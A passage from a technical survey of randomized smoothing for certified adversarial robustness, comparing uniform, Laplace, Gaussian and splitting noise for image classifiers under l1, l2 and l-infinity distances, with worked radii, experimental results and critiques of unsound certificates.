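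Niazi and colleagues tested their noise on a network that classifies whether a person in a photograph is smiling. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 92% with their noise and 45% with equal noise in all directions. At σ = 0.02, it was 92% with their noise and 93% with equal noise. In their noise σ multiplies the neighbours' variation, while in equal noise it is the standard deviation of every pixel, so the same σ does not mean the same strength. The network was not trained on either noise, which lowers accuracy most when the noisy images look least like photographs.

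Unequal noise also breaks some symmetries. The distribution of Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ is unchanged by a rotation or permutation Q only if QΣQᵀ = Σ. Swapping two coordinates meets this condition only if they have equal variances and the same covariances with all the others. For a list of points in space, reordering the points leaves the noise distribution unchanged if every point gets the same distribution, even one with more variance vertically than horizontally. Most rotations would change that distribution, but rotations about the vertical axis would not if the two horizontal variances are equal.

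When the noise depends on the input, its covariance at Qx must be QΣ(x)Qᵀ, where Σ(x) is the covariance at x. For the method of Sun and colleagues, this means that the model must choose the same σ for x and Qx. Using an invariant network to choose σ is enough, because that network is itself smoothed with Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. Noise based on nearest neighbours meets the condition if the reference set contains the transformed copy of every example. Translations need the same check. Fixed additive noise is always compatible with them, but input-dependent noise can change when the input is translated.

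## Real-valued inputs under ℓ1 distance: Laplace or uniform noise

An ℓ1 threat model limits the sum of the absolute changes to an input's values. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an attacker with an ℓ1 radius of 2 can switch two colour values from 0 to 1, or change 510 values by one brightness step (1/255) each. This radius is small for a photograph, since raising every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by one step is a change of ℓ1 length about 590.

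In their table, Schuchardt and colleagues list both uniform and Laplace noise for ℓ1 distance without ranking them. In experiments on images, uniform noise certifies many more predictions than Laplace noise, even though its certified radius has a low upper limit and the radius for Laplace noise has none. This is because the noise strength is adjustable and image networks are more accurate under uniform noise.

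### The three certified radii

Each formula below assumes that every coordinate receives independent noise from the same distribution.

| Noise | Certified ℓ1 radius |
|---|---|
| Laplace with scale λ | −λ log(2(1 − ρ)) |
| Uniform on (−λ, λ) | 2λ(ρ − 1/2) |
| Gaussian with standard deviation σ | σΦ⁻¹(ρ) |

Gaussian noise gives the same radius under ℓ1 distance as under ℓ2 distance, because the ℓ2 length of a change never exceeds its ℓ1 length and the two are equal when only one coordinate changes.

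The uniform radius comes from Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. Under uniform noise, the noisy copies of x fill a cube with side 2λ centred on x. When the attacker moves the input by v, the cube moves with it. In coordinate i the old and new cubes overlap over a length of 2λ − |v_i|, so the overlap takes up a share

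∏ (1 − |v_i|/(2λ))

of each cube. The rest of the new cube consists of points that noisy copies of x never reach. The worst base classifier gives the wrong label on all of them, which does not lower ρ. It places its permitted errors, with total probability 1 − ρ, inside the overlap, where the density is the same for both inputs. The wrong label's share of the vote at x + v is then

(1 − ρ) + 1 − ∏ (1 − |v_i|/(2λ)).

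For a fixed ℓ1 length r, this share is largest when the attacker puts the whole change into one coordinate. It then equals 1 − ρ + r/(2λ), which stays below one half exactly when r < 2λ(ρ − 1/2). For example, with λ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the radius is 0.8. A shift of 0.8 along one axis moves 40% of the cube outside its original position, and adding the permitted 10% of errors brings the wrong label's share to 50%.

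An attack is weaker when it spreads the same total change over many coordinates. The overlap is then close to e^(−r/(2λ)), and at ρ = 0.9 the prediction is safe up to an ℓ1 length about 28% beyond the stated radius. The region that the proof covers is larger than the ℓ1 ball, and their boundaries meet only on the axes.

*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) gives a more general form of the uniform certificate. The probability of any label changes by at most 1/(2λ) per unit of ℓ1 distance, so ρ needs a distance of at least 2λ(ρ − 1/2) to fall to one half. This form also covers a winning label with less than half the vote, and the radius is λ times the gap between the two highest probabilities. In the first section's example, where one label has 45% and ten others share the rest evenly, the gap is 39.5 percentage points and the radius is 0.395λ.

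The Laplace radius, which Teng, Lee and Yuan derived in 2019, has an even shorter proof. The density of Laplace noise is proportional to exp(−‖z‖₁/λ). Shifting z by v changes ‖z‖₁ by at most ‖v‖₁, so the likelihood ratio never exceeds exp(‖v‖₁/λ). The wrong label starts with probability 1 − ρ and can grow by at most this factor. It therefore stays below one half if

(1 − ρ) · e^(r/λ) < 1/2,

and solving for r gives the formula in the table. A classifier that errs whenever the noise in one particular coordinate exceeds r attains the bound, because the likelihood ratio has its maximum value throughout that region.

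This is the privacy inequality from the first section with δ = 0 and ε = r/λ. PixelDP used the same inequality with a stricter test, which certifies a radius of only (λ/2) log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) when there are two labels. At ρ = 0.99 that radius is 2.3λ, compared with 3.9λ for the exact radius.

In all three cases, the worst base classifier can depend on just one coordinate. Yang and colleagues prove this for any independent, symmetric noise with a log-concave density. The ℓ1 radius is then the value that one coordinate of the noise stays below with probability ρ, and no larger radius is provable from ρ alone. Two such noises can therefore be compared for ℓ1 distance using only their one-dimensional quantiles.

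### The radii at equal strength

With a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, uniform noise has λ = √3 and Laplace noise has λ = 1/√2. The ρ in the last row of the table is the highest that 100,000 samples can establish at α = 0.001.

| ρ | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| 0.99 | 1.70 | 2.33 | 2.77 |
| 0.999 | 1.73 | 3.09 | 4.39 |
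| 0.99993 | 1.73 | 3.81 | 6.28 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius until ρ reaches about 0.93, where Gaussian noise overtakes it. Laplace noise passes uniform noise near 0.94 and Gaussian noise near 0.95.

When the vote is close, the radius depends on the density of the noise at zero. Raising ρ slightly above one half moves the quantile by the increase in ρ divided by that density, so a lower density gives a larger radius. Among symmetric single-peaked densities with the same variance, the uniform density has the lowest peak. When the vote is nearly unanimous, the radius depends on the tails of the noise. Uniform noise has no tails, so its radius cannot exceed λ = √3σ even if every noisy copy gets the same label. For this reason Lee and colleagues called their own uniform certificate "inadequate", and they published no experiments with it.

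### Choosing the noise strength for the radius

The ceiling on the uniform radius is a problem only if σ is fixed. Someone who needs a certified radius of 2 can choose a wider noise and then needs a less decisive vote. This is the smallest ρ that certifies an ℓ1 radius of 2 at several noise strengths:

| σ | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | impossible | 0.977 | 0.970 |
| 1.5 | 0.885 | 0.909 | 0.924 |
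| 2.0 | 0.789 | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| 3.0 | 0.692 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

Uniform noise requires a smaller majority than Laplace noise when σ is more than about 0.65 times the target radius. The base classifier becomes less accurate as σ grows, so the choice of noise depends on how quickly its accuracy falls, which only experiments can show.

Yang and colleagues ran these experiments with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. As in their other comparisons, they reported the best result over all noise strengths at each radius, with 100,000 samples per image:

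| Certified accuracy | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 | r = 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 19% | 14% |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 27% | 18% |

Uniform noise won at every radius, and it also clearly beat Gaussian noise. The comparison was slightly uneven, because σ went up to 3.5 for uniform noise but only to 1.5 for Laplace and Gaussian noise. Uniform noise needs σ above 2.3 to be measured at radius 4, so the wider range was necessary, but stronger Laplace noise might also have done better at large radii. Radius 0.5 doesn't require such strong noise, and uniform noise still led there by seven points on ImageNet and nine on CIFAR-10.

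Stability training, which penalizes a network when its outputs for a clean image and a noisy copy differ, further raised uniform noise's certified accuracy on ImageNet, from 25% to 39% at radius 4. Yang and colleagues retrained only their best models this way, so they have no comparable results for Laplace noise. In their introduction, they report a lead of more than 30 points on CIFAR-10 at radii of 1.5 and above, but that lead comes from better training and extra data as well as the new noise. The change of noise alone accounts for 27 of the 32 points at radius 2 and 15 of the 30 at radius 4.

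The radii are similar on the two datasets, although an ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. Yang and colleagues prove that, in general, the ℓ1 radius cannot grow with the dimension if the certificate uses only ρ and the noise must leave inputs that are a fixed distance apart distinguishable.

Hong and colleagues found the opposite ranking. In their CIFAR-10 comparison at variance 1, with noise tailored to each input, Laplace noise gave the best trade-off for ℓ1 distance. This is consistent with the formulas, because fixing the variance rules out wider uniform noise, and tailoring the noise raises ρ, which favours Laplace noise. As with ℓ2 distance, their certificate is limited because it holds the tailored noise fixed.

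### Why networks do better under uniform noise

The larger radius at moderate ρ explains only part of the gap. Yang and colleagues attribute much more of it to training, because their image networks classify more accurately under uniform noise than under Laplace or Gaussian noise of the same σ.

The effect depends on the architecture. A fully connected network was equally accurate under all three noises at the same σ. Uniform noise still gave it higher certified accuracy, but by a smaller margin, so this advantage is due to the certificate. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, classified more accurately under uniform noise, and the Wide ResNet showed a larger difference. Convolutional networks compute features from small patches of neighbouring pixels, which suggests that the noise's behaviour within a patch matters.

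Two further tests used a fixed rotation of the whole pixel space, which mixes the values of different pixels. Rotating only the images preserved part of uniform noise's advantage, while rotating only the noise eliminated it. Rotating the noise makes each pixel's noise a combination of thousands of independent values, which is nearly Gaussian whatever the original distribution was.

One possible explanation is that uniform noise has sharp limits. If 25 neighbouring pixels have the same true value, the midpoint between their highest and lowest noisy values estimates it with a standard error of 0.09σ under uniform noise. Under Gaussian noise, the best estimate is the average, with a standard error of 0.2σ. A convolutional network could exploit this difference on flat patches of an image. This cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the advantage remained on rotated images, which have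 no flat patches.

These results come from images and may not carry over to tables of measurements or sensor readings. The quantile formulas still hold for such data, but the base classifier's accuracy under each noise has to be tested again. The noise distribution used in training also has to match the one used for the vote. At σ = 0.5, Yang and colleagues got the best ordinary accuracy when the two matched, so a network already trained on Gaussian noise is a poor starting point for uniform smoothing.

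Much stronger Gaussian-based classifiers have appeared since. A Gaussian ℓ2 certificate is also an ℓ1 certificate with the same radius, so the 2025 results of Hedayatnia and colleagues apply here unchanged. They certify 64% of their ImageNet test images at radius 1.0 and 40% at 2.0, compared with 55% and 48% for uniform noise with stability training in 2020. These figures don't show which noise is better, because the newer classifier is much stronger and its test set has only 100 images. Still, anyone who needs an ℓ1 guarantee for photographs should try a Gaussian denoiser before training a network for uniform noise. Using the fixed range of pixel values improves certificates further. Levine and Feizi do this by replacing additive noise with splitting noise, while *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) keeps the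 additive noise and tightens the proof.

### Wulff crystals

Uniform noise on a cube suits ℓ1 distance because of the cube's shape. The overlap argument works for uniform noise on any set S of volume 1. After a shift v, the wrong label's share can be as large as 1 − ρ plus the volume of the shifted set that lies outside S. The best shape for S is therefore the one where the worst small shift moves the least volume outside the original set.

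When a convex shape shifts a short distance, the lost volume is the length of the shift times the size of the shape's shadow in that direction. An ℓ1 attacker does the most damage by moving along an axis, so only the shadows along the axes matter. In two dimensions, a shape of area 1 casts a shadow along each axis of width 1 if it is a square with sides parallel to the axes, 1.13 if it is a disc, and 1.41 if it is a square standing on its corner.

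The differences grow with the dimension. The standing square becomes a cross-polytope, which is the ball of ℓ1 distance. Yang and colleagues calculate the shadows in high dimension, and converting them to equal σ gives the radius near ρ = 1/2:

| Shape of volume 1 | Size of shadow along an axis | σ per coordinate | Radius near ρ = 1/2, at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 1 | 0.289 | 3.46(ρ − 1/2) |
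| Ball | √e ≈ 1.65 | 0.242 | 2.51(ρ − 1/2) |
| Cross-polytope | e ≈ 2.72 | 0.260 | 1.41(ρ − 1/2) |

The formulas for uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise grow at exactly these rates near ρ = 1/2. In high dimension, nearly all Gaussian noise lies close to the surface of a ball, and nearly all Laplace noise close to that of a cross-polytope. The shape of the noise therefore determines the radius when the vote is close.

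Yang and colleagues prove that the cube is the best possible shape for ℓ1 distance, using a result from the physics of crystals. In 1901 George Wulff described the shape that a crystal takes when its surface energy depends on the direction each facet faces and its volume is fixed. The connection takes three steps:

1. The largest volume lost over all corners of the attacker's ball is at least the average over those corners.
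2. This average is a sum over the surface of S in which each piece counts according to its direction, so it has the form of a surface energy. The Wulff crystal minimizes it.
3. The crystal has the same symmetry as the attacker's ball, so it loses equal volume towards every corner. Its largest loss equals its average loss, and no other shape can do better.

The crystal is a cube for ℓ1 distance and a ball for ℓ2. For ℓ∞ it is a zonotope, a shape made by adding line segments, with one segment for each corner of the ℓ∞ ball. In two dimensions this is a square rotated 45 degrees, and in three dimensions it is a rhombic dodecahedron. In high dimension the zonotope is hard to sample from, and a ball works almost as well. However, no noise distribution gives much certified robustness under ℓ∞ distance in high dimension.

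A second theorem extends the result from uniform noise to general densities. It compares symmetric densities whose level sets, the regions where the density exceeds a given value, have the same volumes. Among these, the density with level sets shaped like the Wulff crystal gives the largest radius when ρ is close to 1/2. The theorem does not apply when ρ is large, so it does not conflict with Laplace noise's lead at ρ = 0.99. It also fixes the volumes of the level sets instead of σ.

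The theorem also does not single out uniform noise among distributions with cubic level sets. One alternative has density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), where ‖z‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the coordinates. Like Laplace noise, it has no upper limit on its ℓ1 radius, but at equal σ its radius is almost the same as that of uniform noise until ρ reaches 1 − 1/(2d), where d is the number of coordinates. For CIFAR-10 that point is 0.9998, and the extra radius between there and the sampling ceiling is about 0.0005σ. For ImageNet the point is above the ceiling, so 100,000 samples cannot reach it.

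In the CIFAR-10 experiments, other noises with cubic level sets matched uniform noise after tuning but never outperformed it. Two noises with level sets of other shapes did worse. Uniform noise is the natural choice among the cubic ones because it is the easiest to sample and has no second parameter to tune.

### Symmetries

Symmetry does not help to choose between uniform and Laplace noise because, as the first section noted, both respect translations, permutations and sign flips. Together these make up all the isometries of ℓ1 distance, since a linear map that preserves this distance must permute the corners of the ℓ1 ball, which lie one unit from the origin in both directions along each axis.

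Most rotations change the Laplace and uniform noise distributions. For example, rotating the point (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which raises its ℓ1 length from 1 to 1.41 and lowers the Laplace density there. With either noise, rotating a set of points can therefore change the smoothed prediction even if the base classifier is invariant to rotation. Gaussian noise preserves this invariance and still certifies an ℓ1 radius. For a close vote, the Gaussian radius is 72% of the uniform radius at the same σ, and above ρ = 0.93 it exceeds the uniform radius.

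### Replacing the vote with a local approximation

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports far higher ℓ1 figures than any above. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2, it reports 82.7% for uniform noise and 78.4% for Laplace noise, compared with 43.7% for sampled uniform smoothing. On ImageNet at radius 1, the figures are 66.3% and 63.1%, compared with 48.2%. The method saves time by not running the network on noisy copies, which also removes the basis of the guarantee.

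The "Laplace bridge" in the title is a formula for converting one probability distribution into another and has no connection with Laplace noise. The method works as follows:

1. It runs the network once on the clean input and computes how the network's internal features respond to very small changes.
2. It assumes that this linear response also holds for the full noise. The scores of the labels then have an approximately normal distribution with a known mean and covariance.
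3. It replaces this distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one.
4. It draws samples from the Dirichlet distribution, counts how often the predicted label has the highest probability, and computes a lower confidence bound on that frequency.
5. It puts the bound into the usual radius formula in place of ρ.

The confidence bound covers only the random error in step 4. A certificate needs a lower bound on how often the actual network returns the label under noise, and drawing more Dirichlet samples provides no information about that. The paper gives no error bound for the linear approximation in step 2. Its theorem about step 3 applies when the scores vary little, contains an unspecified constant, and is not used to compute the radius. If the approximation gives ρ as 0.99 when the true value is 0.4, the certificate is invalid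 at any confidence level.

The paper's ℓ2 results on CIFAR-10, which use σ = 0.5 and networks trained without noise, indicate that such errors are common. At that noise strength, a certified radius of 0.5 requires the network to classify at least 84% of an image's noisy copies correctly. According to the approximation, 81.1% of test images meet this requirement. Under ordinary smoothing, which runs the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each image, only 0.8% do. The sampling error is below half a percentage point, so it cannot explain the difference. The gap probably arises because the linear approximation does not capture how badly a network trained without noise performs under strong noise, although the paper presents the gap as evidence that its method works without noisy training.

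The basis is even weaker for ℓ1 distance. The paper states that its theory covers only Gaussian noise and ℓ2 distance. Its approximation uses only the covariance of the noise, so uniform and Laplace noise with the same σ produce the same estimate of ρ, and the results cannot show which noise a network tolerates better. The sampled baselines in the same comparison are more informative. For networks trained with noise, they come within five points of the figures Yang and colleagues reported, and uniform noise beats Laplace noise at every radius on both datasets.

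## Pixel values with a fixed range: splitting noise and box constraints

The formulas for uniform, Laplace and Gaussian noise hold for any real-valued input. In an ordinary image, however, each pixel value is one of 256 levels between 0 and 1 (0, 1/255, 2/255 and so on). An attacker's image must use the same levels, because the file format can store nothing else. Levine and Feizi used these limits to design splitting noise for ℓ1 distance. It certifies more images than additive uniform noise, and one version has no sampling error.

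### Information lost to wide additive noise

Large ℓ1 radii require noise much wider than the range of a pixel. At σ = 3.5, uniform noise has half-width λ = 6.06, so the noisy copy of a pixel can lie anywhere from −6.06 to 7.06. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 is equally likely to produce a given noisy value between −5.06 and 6.06, so the 92% of noisy values that fall in that range carry no information about the original. Only values outside it do. For example, a noisy value of 6.36 is possible only if the original was at least 0.3.

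A network trained on such images has to learn to ignore most of its input. Simpler models can find the informative ends. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) used uniform noise to train models that compare one feature at a time with a cut-off. The data lay between 0 and 1, but the learned cut-offs were often outside that range. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly fell as the noise grew.

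### How splitting noise works

Splitting noise replaces all the uninformative values with a single one. When λ is at least 0.5, it draws a threshold s_i for each pixel, uniformly between 0 and 2λ. A threshold below 1 cuts the pixel's range into two intervals, and the noisy value is the midpoint of the interval that contains the pixel. A threshold of 1 or more makes no cut, so the noisy value is 1/2.

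For a pixel of 0.3 with λ = 1, a threshold of 0.8 gives the interval from 0 to 0.8 and a noisy value of 0.4, the interval's midpoint. A threshold of 0.2 gives the interval from 0.2 to 1 and a noisy value of 0.6. A threshold of 1.4 lies outside the pixel range, so the noisy value is 0.5. The values 0.4 and 0.6 give the network bounds on the original pixel, since 0.4 occurs only when the pixel is at most 0.8 and 0.6 only when it is above 0.2. When λ is below 0.5, further thresholds spaced 2λ apart cut the range into more pieces.

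The ℓ1 guarantee takes three steps:

1. Suppose an attacker changes pixel i by δ_i. The noisy value changes only if the threshold falls between the old pixel value and the new one, which has probability |δ_i|/(2λ).
2. The probability that this happens in at least one pixel is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). This is the union bound.
3. If it happens in no pixel, the network receives exactly the same input as before and returns the same label. The probability of any label can therefore change by at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ).

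The certified radius is then λ times the gap between the two highest label probabilities, the same as for additive uniform noise. If the thresholds are independent, adding uniform noise, collapsing the uninformative range to 1/2 and moving the two ends next to it produces exactly the distribution of splitting noise. Splitting noise is therefore consistent with the theorem of Yang and colleagues that a cube is the best shape for ℓ1 distance. Its radius at a given ρ is no larger than that of uniform noise, but networks reach a higher ρ with it because they have less to learn. Levine and Feizi tried putting a trained denoiser in front of the network for additive noise, and the performance gap between the two noises remained.

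### One random number for all pixels

The union bound holds however the thresholds of different pixels depend on each other. A single random number can therefore drive all of them. Two pixels are enough to show this. Let λ = 0.5, so that thresholds lie between 0 and 1, and use the same threshold s for both pixels. The attacker changes (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4), a change of ℓ1 length 0.4. The table shows one threshold from the middle of each fifth of the range:

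| Threshold s | Noisy copy of (0.8, 0.2) | Noisy copy of (0.6, 0.4) | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) | yes |
| 0.3 | (0.65, 0.15) | (0.65, 0.65) | no |
| 0.5 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.25) | yes |
| 0.7 | (0.85, 0.35) | (0.35, 0.35) | no |
| 0.9 | (0.45, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.45) | yes |

The noisy copies differ for 40% of the thresholds, which is exactly the limit ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) = 0.4. A base classifier that answers "yes" when the first value exceeds the second by more than 0.4 gives that answer 60% of the time for the original input and 20% of the time for the altered one, so its probability of answering "yes" changes by the most the limit allows.

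Additive noise does not allow the same shortcut. Levine and Feizi add the same uniform random number to both pixels, so the difference between them does not change. The same classifier then always returns "yes" for the original input and never for the altered one. This is a change of 100 percentage points in the probability of "yes", but the formula for independent noise allows only 40, so a certificate based on it would be false.

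### Certificates without sampling

With 256 levels, only finitely many thresholds matter. Levine and Feizi place them halfway between neighbouring levels, which leaves 2λ · 255 possible values. Independent thresholds would require running the network for every combination across all pixels, which is infeasible. With one shared random number, 2λ · 255 runs cover every case and give the exact vote. This takes 441 runs at σ = 0.5 and 3,091 at σ = 3.5, compared with the usual 100,000 samples.

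Using the same threshold for every pixel works badly when λ is large. Whenever the threshold exceeds 1, the network receives a uniformly grey image, whatever the input. At σ = 3.5 this happens in 92% of runs, so the smoothed classifier always returns the label of the grey image. The smoothed classifier is constant for every λ above 1. To avoid this, Levine and Feizi give each pixel a fixed offset, drawn pseudorandomly at training time and stored with the model. Pixel i's threshold is the shared random number plus its offset v_i, wrapped around at 2λ. Each run then hides most pixels but reveals a different few.

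An exact vote has no sampling ceiling, and it also gives the runner-up's exact share. But even a prediction without a certificate requires all the runs, whereas sampled smoothing can predict from a hundred noisy copies. The number of runs also grows with the number of pixel levels. A 16-bit medical image has 65,536 levels and would need about 795,000 runs at σ = 3.5, so sampling would take less computation.

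Enumeration also avoids a flaw in the usual implementation of smoothing. Computers round the result when they add noise to a pixel value, and its last digits can contain information about the original value. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* gives an example in which smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example lies at distance 0.8, and uses the effect to create false certificates for CIFAR-10. It also proposes a correction that barely slows the computation. The deterministic form of splitting noise doesn't need this correction, because if no threshold separates two images, the network receives identical bits for both and returns the same label, as long as the hardware computes it reproducibly.

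### Results against additive uniform noise

Levine and Feizi copied the experimental conditions of Yang and colleagues and label noise levels by σ = λ/√3 for both noises. As before, each figure is the best over all noise levels:

| Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 | r = 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive uniform | 70.5% | 58.4% | 43.2% | 26.0% | 17.1% |
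| Additive uniform, stability training | 71.1% | 60.4% | 47.1% | 38.6% | 27.1% |
| Deterministic splitting | 72.3% | 63.1% | 51.3% | 42.7% | 33.6% |
| Deterministic splitting, stability training | 71.2% | 61.0% | 49.4% | 42.7% | 36.5% |

With the better training method for each noise, the lead grows from about one point at radius 0.5 to nine at radius 4.0. Certifying an image at σ = 3.5 took 0.41 seconds instead of 13.44. On ImageNet, splitting noise did better at all three noise levels tested, with and without stability training. Stability training helped splitting noise less than additive noise, and at high noise levels on ImageNet it seemed to lower ordinary accuracy.

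To separate the causes, Levine and Feizi also tested splitting noise with independent thresholds and ordinary sampling. At moderate noise levels, this did about as well as additive noise, and only the deterministic form did better. The gain at these levels therefore comes from computing the vote exactly, and a sampled certificate that tracked the runner-up might recover part of it. At high noise levels, independent splitting noise also did much better than additive noise, so most of the gain comes from better classification. With standard training at σ = 3.5, ordinary accuracy was 65.4% for deterministic splitting noise and 53.4% for additive noise.

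Any newer ℓ1 method should have to beat these figures. The additive uniform baseline in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reaches 29.2% at radius 3.0, while splitting noise had reached 42.7% five years earlier.

### The cost in symmetry

Fixed offsets generally break permutation symmetry. Let λ = 0.5 again and give the second pixel an offset of 0.3. Take a base classifier that outputs "yes" if exactly one of the two noisy values is above 1/2. For the input (0.6, 0.3), the first pixel is above its threshold when the shared number is below 0.6, and the second when it is above 0.7. These ranges do not overlap, so the classifier outputs "yes" 90% of the time. For (0.3, 0.6), both pixels are above their thresholds when the shared number is below 0.3, and only the second is when it is above 0.7, so the classifier outputs "yes" only 30% of the time. Swapping the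 pixels therefore changes the smoothed prediction, even though the base classifier does not depend on their order.

The noise distribution still stays the same under a permutation that moves every pixel to a position with the same offset. Photograph classifiers don't need to ignore arbitrary reorderings of pixels, but mirror images or quarter turns may matter, for example in microscopy. Equal offsets at positions that mirror each other preserve mirror symmetry, and equal offsets at the four positions that a quarter turn exchanges preserve quarter-turn symmetry.

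This repair fails for a list of points whose label should not change under any reordering. To preserve this invariance, all points must share the same three offsets, one for each coordinate. At most 3/(2λ) of the runs then provide any information about the input, so the smoothed classifier is constant once λ exceeds 3. Independent thresholds also preserve the invariance, but they require sampling again, which reintroduces sampling error. The table in Schuchardt et al. does not show this trade-off because it has no row for splitting noise.

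Neither form has translation symmetry. Adding a constant to every pixel pushes some images out of the permitted range, so translations are not a group action on this domain.

### Keeping the attacker inside the box

The fixed range also improves certificates without changing the noise. Voracek and Hein derive new ℓ1 certificates from the fact that an adversarial image must lie in the box [0, 1]^d, since anyone can detect one outside it. They report significant improvements with the same classifiers.

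Additive uniform noise shows where such a gain comes from. Its ordinary radius assumes that the attacker puts the whole change into one pixel. Inside the box, a single pixel can change by at most 1, so a longer attack must spread over several pixels, which weakens it. By the overlap formula in the previous section, the prediction is safe as long as

∏ (1 − |v_i|/(2λ)) > 3/2 − ρ.

If the image contains enough fully black and fully white values, the worst attack that remains switches as many of them as it can from one extreme to the other. For σ = 3.5 this gives:

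| ρ | Ordinary ℓ1 radius | Radius inside the box | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.21 | 1.23 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 3.64 | 4.15 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 4.85 | 5.94 | 22% |
| 0.99 | 5.94 | 7.83 | 32% |

An image with only intermediate greys does slightly better, because each pixel can change less. By this calculation the gain cannot exceed 39%, which is the limit for a unanimous vote and a change spread over very many pixels. There is no gain at radii up to 0.5, since every pixel can change by that much in at least one direction.

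The product in the formula requires independent noise, so deterministic splitting noise does not get the same improvement. An attacker who knows the offsets can choose pixels whose thresholds separate old from new values in different runs. The probabilities then add up in full, as in the two-pixel example.

The box also does not improve the Gaussian certificate for ℓ2 distance. Under Gaussian noise, how much a perturbation can change the smoothed classifier's output depends only on the perturbation's Euclidean length, and the box allows long perturbations. Every CIFAR-10 image is at least 27.7 away from some corner of the box.

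### Discarding noisy copies outside a feasible set

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) restricts the noisy copies instead of the attacker. It studies Gaussian noise and ℓ2 distance when the system discards every noisy copy outside some fixed set and takes the vote among the rest. The winning label's share of the retained copies, ρ, is a fraction whose denominator is the probability of keeping a copy. That probability also changes when the attacker moves the input, so ρ can't simply be put into the usual formula σΦ⁻¹(ρ). For example, if the system discards nine copies in ten and a label wins 90% of the rest, only 9% of all noisy copies support it.

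Whether the usual formula still holds depends on the shape of the set. Khilji and colleagues prove that it does for every convex set, meaning a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The box is convex, so Gaussian noise restricted to valid pixel values keeps the ordinary certificate, and the radius grows if the network classifies such images more reliably. Sampling this noise by discarding every image with an invalid pixel is impractical, because with σ = 0.5 even a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image stays inside the box with probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. Redrawing each pixel's noise until that pixel is valid gives the same distribution with little extra computation. Clipping invalid values to 0 or 1 is even simpler and needs no new theorem, since the clipping counts as part of the base classifier.

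For sets that are not convex, the formula can fail even in one dimension. Let σ = 1, keep only noisy values below −1 or above 1, and label them "left" or "right". At the input −0.1, "left" gets 57.6% of the retained copies, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. The label actually changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Khilji and colleagues repair the certificate by counting discarded copies in the total. If s_A and s_B are the shares of all noisy copies that are both retained and labelled A or B, with A the winner and B the runner-up, the radius is

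(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B)),

which here equals exactly 0.1.

The error also matters for real networks. Khilji and colleagues tested a publicly released CIFAR-10 model at σ = 0.25, keeping only noisy copies on which the network was more than 90% confident. At radius 0.5, the faulty calculation gives a certified accuracy of 60.1%, and the repaired one gives 32.0%. Among 128 images chosen without looking at the model's output, they confirmed 12 whose label changes inside the falsely certified radius.

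Filtering did not help in their image experiments, even with a valid certificate. Without the filter, the released model reached 39.2% at radius 0.5. On CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set of 2,000 similar images, they used a different non-convex filter, for which they could bound how widely the retained copies spread. Using this bound, they correctly certified 892 images at radius 0.2, compared with 725 using the repaired formula and 948 using smoothing without a filter.

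## Real-valued inputs under ℓ∞ distance: why no noise does well in high dimension

Under an ℓ∞ threat model, the attacker can change every input value at once, but each only by a limited amount. For images, researchers often set the limit at 8/255, or eight brightness steps per colour value. These small changes can add up to a large ℓ2 distance. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by eight steps gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values, the distance is 12.2, about four times the largest ℓ2 radius in the ImageNet results above.

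Gaussian noise gives a larger ℓ∞ radius than uniform or Laplace noise, although the table by Schuchardt and colleagues pairs ℓ∞ distance with those two and lists Gaussian noise only for ℓ2. Uniform noise at ordinary strengths cannot certify a change of even one brightness step. The Gaussian radius also shrinks as the input dimension grows, and no other noise can avoid this if the certificate uses only ρ and distant inputs must stay distinguishable.

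### Radii when every value can change

The numbers in this table are for σ = 1 and ρ = 0.99:

| Noise | Certified ℓ∞ radius | CIFAR-10 | In brightness steps | ImageNet, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | σΦ⁻¹(ρ)/√d | 0.042 | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Laplace | about λΦ⁻¹(ρ)/√d | 0.030 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Uniform | 2λ(1 − (3/2 − ρ)^(1/d)) | 0.0008 | 0.2 | 0.004 |

On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise covers the usual attack of eight steps, Laplace noise narrowly misses it, and uniform noise is nowhere near.

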